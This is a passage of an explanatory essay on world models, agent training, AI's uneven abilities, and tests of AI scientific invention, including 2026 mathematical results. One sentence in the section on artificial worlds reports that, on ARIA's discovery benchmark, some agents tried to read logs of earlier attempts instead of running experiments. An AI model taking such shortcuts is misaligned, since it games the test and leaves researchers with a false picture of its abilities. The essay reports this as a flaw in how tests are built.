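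It is less clear how long Genie 4's worlds last. Gangwar reported two minutes of consistency, "double Genie 3's limit". But Google had given "a few minutes" for Genie 3, and its page for Genie 4 lists "around a minute" of continuous interaction as a limitation. Two minutes is double Genie 3's limit only if that limit means Project Genie's 60-second sessions or Genie 3's one minute of visual memory. Genie 4's worlds look and sound much better than Genie 3's, but these figures don't show that they stay consistent for longer.

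### Do world models make better agents?

The clearest evidence comes from Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learned Minecraft without playing the real game until it was tested. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), researchers trained a world model with 2 billion weights on recordings of people playing. The agent then practised inside that model. Starting from a recorded moment, it chose actions, the model generated what would happen next, and reinforcement learning strengthened the choices that led towards the goal.

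Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data. Obtaining them takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and a long chain of preparations. An earlier Dreamer, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had also found diamonds, but needed up to 100 million steps of play in the real game. Dreamer 4 did much better than VPT, an OpenAI agent, with a hundredth of the data. It was still unreliable, reaching a diamond in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. More importantly, agents that practised in the world model beat agents that only imitated the recordings. The model's context was 192 frames, under ten seconds of play, so a world model can be useful for training long before it can keep a world consistent for minutes.

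To build SIMA 2, a more general agent, the SIMA Team (2025, *SIMA 2*) fine-tuned a small Gemini model on a mix of gameplay, mostly by people, and ordinary Gemini training data. The ordinary data was meant to preserve the model's ability to talk and reason. SIMA 2 receives only what is on the screen and responds with key presses and mouse movements. The team trained it on seven commercial games and several research environments, then tested it on games it had never played, including Minecraft, where it was given 50 tasks. It came much closer to human performance than SIMA 1 did, and it could follow instructions in photorealistic worlds that Genie 3 had just generated.

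SIMA 2 can also improve without new human examples. In an unfamiliar game, one Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, another Gemini model scores the attempts, and SIMA 2 trains on the results. The team ran the same loop in Genie 3 worlds. In principle, an agent could practise like this indefinitely, moving to a new world each time it mastered one. But most of SIMA 2's skill came from people playing ordinary games, and improvement in Genie's worlds doesn't show that an agent has improved elsewhere. Dreamer 4 is stronger evidence than SIMA 2 that world models improve agents, though in only one game.

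Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has made the most practical use of Genie so far. In February 2026 it adapted Genie 3 into a driving simulator called the Waymo World Model, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie (world model)*. Simulation suits driving because it can repeat dangerous situations that are rare on real roads, such as a child running into the road. The adoption shows that Waymo's engineers found Genie worth building on, but not how much the simulator has improved the cars.

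### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and two other Google DeepMind researchers (2025) proved mathematically that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however its makers built it.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other, and with rules that do not change. The agent must handle goals made of up to n steps in sequence. Its success rate on each goal may fall short of the best possible rate by at most a fraction δ. Then anyone who can observe what the agent chooses for different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

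|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on some fraction of pushes. The agent's goal is for the door to open either at most k times in 100 pushes or more than k times, and it must commit to one with its first move. If it switches from choosing "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 70, it is behaving as though the door opens 70% of the time. An observer can recover that estimate from the agent's choices even if no part of the program stores it explicitly.

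For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent that handles goals of 101 steps and succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent must still have the probability right to within 0.1. With two-step goals, even a perfect agent is only guaranteed to have it right to within 0.71, which is nearly useless. Long-term planning therefore forces an agent to have an accurate model, and Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that care only about the next step need not have one. But if the robot's glass tips over once in a thousand reaches, the 101-step agent is only guaranteed to have the probability right to within 0.006, six times the probability itself, so it could be competent by this standard and know nothing about the danger.

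The physical world is not finite or fully observed, which limits how directly the theorem applies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the assumptions and extends the result to less general agents. Neither paper explains how to build a world model. The theorem supports Hassabis's view that AGI needs a world model, but it is equally compatible with a language model that learns one in its weights and never generates video.

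### Objections

Genie's worlds still drift. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collected examples that viewers spotted in Google's own demonstrations. A castle tower changed from square to round, and a motorcyclist gained a helmet although the prompt specified that he wore none. These are informal observations, but Google also lists object permanence as a limitation. A conventional game engine doesn't have this problem, because it stores the position and state of every object until something changes them. Drift matters less for practising short skills, as Dreamer 4 suggests, than for learning to tidy a house, where a robot has to find the cup it put away ten minutes ago.

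Physics that looks right but isn't could do more harm, because an agent would learn the errors without anyone noticing. A watermelon can burst convincingly in a clip even if its mass and momentum are wrong. Popular AI noted that Google had published no benchmark comparing Genie 4's predictions with measured motion. On the December 2025 podcast, Hassabis had said that the previous generation of models looked realistic to a casual viewer but were not accurate enough to rely on for robotics. His lab was building tests like school physics experiments, with balls rolling down slopes, to measure the models' accuracy.

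Yann LeCun objects to predicting pixels. Most of the detail in a video, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and irrelevant to any decision. He argues that a model that has to generate this detail wastes most of its capacity, and he would rather train models to predict an abstract representation of the scene without it. The Genie models partly avoid this problem because they predict compressed tokens or frames, but his objection still applies because the compression has to preserve enough detail to rebuild the picture.

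The choice depends on what the model is for. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A robot planning how to reach around a glass does not need to predict the reflections on it, so LeCun is probably right about that case. But SIMA 2 acts on what appears on a screen, and a robot acts on what its cameras record, so a simulator for training them has to produce images. An abstract prediction would be useless to any agent that did not share the simulator's internal representation.

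Other critics think that language models already hold enough of a world model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, gives this view some support. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that the model scored 87% on a test of physical and spatial reasoning, ahead of every other frontier model. To teach a four-legged robot to open a pedal bin and throw away cans, Argon built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a conventional physics engine, and practised there. If a model can write an accurate simulation whenever it needs one, it may have less use for a simulator like Genie that learned its physics from video.

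This does not refute what Hassabis said in June. Gemini models learn from images and video as well as text, so Argon's success can't be credited to text and code alone. A bin with a pedal is also easy to describe as rigid parts and hinges. Cloth, food and crowds are much harder to describe, and a model that has learned from video may handle them better. Google is also trying the two models together. In one experiment, Argon plans a robot's task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions, and Genie 4 generates the scene.

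### What would show that the training transfers

A convincing test would train two copies of the same robot controller with equal computing power, one in Genie and the other in a conventional simulator or on more real-world recordings. Both would then attempt the same tasks hundreds of times in real rooms new to both, with every failure counted. If the copy trained in Genie succeeded more often, and its lead grew with more practice, it would be learning something true about the world from Genie.

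An easier test of Genie's predictions would be to run ten controllers in it, rank them, and check whether they rank in the same order on real robots. Popular AI also suggested hiding an object behind a wall, sending the agent away, and checking whether the object is still there when the agent returns. Google's launch material for Genie 4 contains demonstrations but no comparison of this kind.

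## Consistency and invention

Hassabis calls language models "jagged intelligences" because their abilities are uneven. On Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast, he said that they could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still made trivial logic mistakes if a question was posed in a certain way, and that they couldn't play a decent game of chess.

### Jagged intelligence

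In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. A year earlier, two specialised DeepMind systems had reached silver, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took days.

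A few weeks after the gold, Google's data-science site Kaggle opened Game Arena, where general-purpose models play games against each other. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess tournament, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came third. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, lost its match because it kept proposing illegal moves. Game Arena added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf in early 2026. By then, Gemini 3 models led the chess rankings, but a free chess program on a phone would still have beaten them.

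Hassabis thinks such failures have several causes. A model receives a word as one or two tokens and may never process its letters separately, so it can miscount them. Models can also use their thinking time to check a draft answer or run a tool on it, but they don't do so reliably, and he put progress on this at about halfway. And they often give an answer when they should express uncertainty. A model computes a probability for each next token, but this measures confidence in the wording. A correct statement of Einstein's birthplace may have a low probability because there are a dozen ways to phrase it. AlphaFold gives a confidence score with its predictions, and Hassabis wants Gemini to do the same for whole statements.

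Hassabis described his standard for consistency in a July 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). A lab would test the system on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then give a few hundred of the world's best experts "a month or two" to find an obvious flaw. If 300 experts each tried 20 questions a day for 40 working days, they would ask 240,000 questions, and a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 questions would turn up about 24 times. Fridman objected that people have obvious limits too. Hassabis is asking for more consistency than any human has, since no one person could pass this test in every subject.

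Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework for measuring progress towards AGI sets a lower standard. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and compares a system's score on each with the scores of a broad sample of adults. It presents the results as a profile, so a very high score for reasoning can't hide a low one for learning. Because it compares systems with ordinary adults, the framework suits Legg's "minimal AGI" better than Hassabis's version.

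Flaws in the tests make it hard to establish whether the newest models still fail in simple ways. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reported on a group led from Yale that rechecked 250 answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Only 12 were real physics errors by the models. After the group fixed the faulty questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. Some of the apparent jaggedness therefore came from the tests. But models do well on physics problems of this kind, so the regrading is weak evidence about silly mistakes on easy questions. The best recent evidence on those mistakes is the DeepMind Institute's admission in September 2026 that current systems still fail at some basic tasks.

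### From solving problems to posing them

Hassabis ranks inventive work by difficulty. Solving a problem someone else has set is the easiest, even when the problem is famous. Posing a conjecture worth studying is harder. Creating a new theory, as Einstein did, or a game as deep and elegant as Go, is the hardest. AlphaGo's Move 37, which no expert expected in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, was a new strategy within a game that people had already invented.

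Hassabis told Fridman that AI systems might eventually solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar award each. He doubted that they could propose a conjecture that the mathematician Terence Tao would consider a deep question about the nature of numbers. A good conjecture, he said, splits the space of hypotheses in two, so that researchers learn something useful whether it turns out true or false.

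Information theory makes that idea exact. If researchers think a conjecture is true with probability p, settling it gives them on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At p = 0.5 that is one bit, and at p = 0.99 it is only 0.08. But a coin toss also yields one bit, and nobody would publish it. The formula leaves out whether the answer matters, which Hassabis calls taste and considers one of the hardest things to reproduce in a machine.

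In *LLMs can’t jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that today's language models can't reach the top level. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a known rule, from induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. Einstein had very little data that conflicted with Newton's gravity, so induction can't account for general relativity. Deduction can't either, because it has to start from the theory's axioms. Zahavy accepts that a model could derive the theory's consequences if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it is "structurally incapable" of formulating them, and suggests simulation as a remedy. His case study shows that general relativity took more than fitting data, but experiments are needed to find out whether a network trained on a great many human explanations can learn to propose new ones.

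### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed several versions of such an experiment. In July 2025 he suggested giving a system everything written up to 1900 and seeing whether it came up with both special and general relativity. On 17 February 2026, in a Bangalore interview identified in Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*, he moved the cutoff to 1911 and asked only for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Kanchwala also gives 1911. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, instead says that the February version had a cutoff of 1901 and asked for Einstein's 1905 papers, which include special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. Hassabis has used a 1901 version too, but the February quotation confirms that he used 1911 in that interview.

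The difficulty depends heavily on the cutoff date. A library that ends in 1900 contains no relativity, while one that runs to the end of 1911 contains special relativity, Minkowski's four-dimensional spacetime, and Einstein's principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. It also contains Einstein's first calculation of how far the Sun bends starlight, about 0.83 arcseconds. It lacks the idea that mass curves space as well as slowing time, which doubles the answer to about 1.7 arcseconds.

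Hassabis has not supplied a scoring rule, but that doubling would make a good one. A model that had absorbed only the 1911 paper would predict 0.83 arcseconds. A model with the full theory would predict 1.7 and also explain why Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds a century, an anomaly astronomers had known about for decades. Examiners could give partial credit for proposing curved spacetime without the right equations, provided they set the marking scheme before seeing any answers.

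The test also requires a model that is capable but has no information from after the cutoff. These requirements conflict because modern models learn from trillions of tokens, and far less digitised text survives from before 1911. Adding more old material increases the risk of including misdated text. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*, Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

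*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two ways to look for such leaks, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The first is to measure how well a model predicts text about each event. A clean model should do noticeably worse on events after its cutoff. The second is to ask the model about the events, where a correct answer about something after 1913 points to a leak. Neither method catches everything. A modern book about an event of 1890, perhaps with a stray remark about Einstein, could get into the training data without leading to a single wrong-era answer.

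A test question can also reveal its own answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a small open model from OpenAI on pairs of rival explanations, some from the history of science and some invented. The model had to pick which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time when the names were disguised, which is no better than guessing. The exception was relativity, where it scored 100% either way because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) revealed the theory. A modern model would recognise relativity from its algebra however carefully an examiner renamed the symbols, so the Einstein test needs a model trained from scratch.

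Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried it. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, showed it observations such as the photoelectric effect, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which is already a large hint about general relativity. The model once suggested, when asked about the photoelectric effect, that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons, but it did not develop the idea. It mostly failed, and has been described as imitating the phrasing of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related. But a hobby-scale model that can barely do physics would fail this test whether or not larger models can invent, so the result is weak evidence about Gemini.

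Artificial worlds avoid the shortage of old text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests hiding laws in such a world and testing whether a system can find a simple theory of them. Because these laws have never been published, a lab can use its best model. In one such study, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned from them but came up with a different wrong law for each system and never found the one they shared. Answers can leak in simulated worlds too. ARIA (2026), the British research funding agency, built a benchmark in which agents have to discover the rules of simulated worlds, and in early runs some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments.

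*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), published in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, proposed rediscovery as a formal test of transformative science. No lab has yet announced running the test with a frontier-scale model.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's best-known general system for making discoveries is AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any candidate automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

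1. It picks some high-scoring programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
2. Gemini models propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The database keeps the best programs, and some that are merely different, as material for the next round.

Keeping different programs matters because a search that only improves its current best can get stuck. The evaluator matters more because it rejects Gemini's mistakes, and even a model that is usually wrong can make progress if something reliable picks out its correct answers.

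In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The saving compounds when a program splits a large matrix repeatedly into smaller blocks. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix has five levels of splitting, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵ as many multiplications, or about 10% fewer. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and sped up part of Gemini's training. In 2026 it raised the best known lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers by one each. Ramsey numbers describe how large a network can be before certain patterns become unavoidable.

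In all of this work, the system solves a problem that someone else has set by writing the evaluator. Hassabis told Fridman that AlphaEvolve was very good at improving something specific, but that a request to "invent a game as good as Go" would be too vague for it, since nobody can write the program that scores the result. He also said it was "not clear" whether a system like it could have come up with the transformer in 2017.

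### The results of 2026

In May 2026 an AI system disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the Millennium Prize problems Hassabis had thought might be solved "eventually". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

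Other results came within days of the Riemann proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports near-simultaneous proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes, which group calculations by how many additions and multiplications they need. It also describes a steady stream of solved conjectures in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. A 16-year-old high-school student produced some of these with an AI pipeline she ran from her laptop.

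These results are extraordinary, but VentureBeat pointed out that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the 1859 passage in which Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis and wrote that he had put the proof aside after "some fleeting vain attempts" because he didn't need it for what he was doing. He posed the question in a sentence, but he first had to realise that the zeta function was the one to study.

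There is a good case that the results reach beyond solving set problems. Finding a long proof requires inventing new definitions and intermediate claims. Mullainathan called the Erdős result a genuine conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) goes further. He expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking, and he compares it to Move 37. AI has met the standard of original mathematics at the highest level.

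The comparison with Move 37 also fits Hassabis's view, since he has always ranked that move below the invention of Go. The proof was joint work, and Mowshowitz (2026) credits both the model and the mathematician in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. It also provided little understanding at first. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A far shorter Lean version followed within days, so this part of the objection may not last. VentureBeat also lists a candidate framework for quantum gravity among November's AI-assisted results. If it survived testing, it would belong with Einstein's work, but physics has no equivalent of Lean for checking it quickly.

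A smaller version of the Einstein test could use a frontier-scale model and a real discovery from AI research. Examiners could ask the model to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found but the model had not seen. They could give it a fixed budget for experiments and measure what share of the human method's gain it achieved. This would come close to answering Hassabis's question about the transformer.

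Such a task would have a score, as a proof does in Lean. But each experiment would be much slower and more expensive than checking a line of proof, and the space of possible methods is enormous. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That seems the best description of AI's current limits, and it suggests those limits could shift if more kinds of work became testable. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes scoring a system's research questions by whether the field later invested in them. If that score proves reliable, labs could train models to ask better questions much as they now train them to write proofs. However, it would reward popular questions, and might have scored Riemann's poorly for its first few years.

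### Has the bar moved?

For decades, people have accused AI sceptics of redefining intelligence whenever a machine meets the old definition. It is reasonable to raise this charge against Hassabis, who was saying AGI was years away when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun.

The dates show that Hassabis did not raise his standard for invention in response to new AI results. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that a system should invent its own hypotheses and not just prove existing ones, a benchmark he said he "always had". Six months later he predicted that AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem and explained why that would not be enough. His changes to the Einstein test have mostly made it easier, since a cutoff of 1911 gives the machine half of Einstein's work. The October 2026 profile still listed original ideas among the things AI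 lacked, although the Erdős and Navier–Stokes results were already out. It appeared a month before the Riemann proof, so it can't show how he regards that result.

However, his standard is vague, which causes some of the suspicion. He told Fridman that a system should probably produce several inventions in different fields, but did not say how many. He also has not said who would judge whether a new game is as beautiful as Go, which took players centuries to appreciate.
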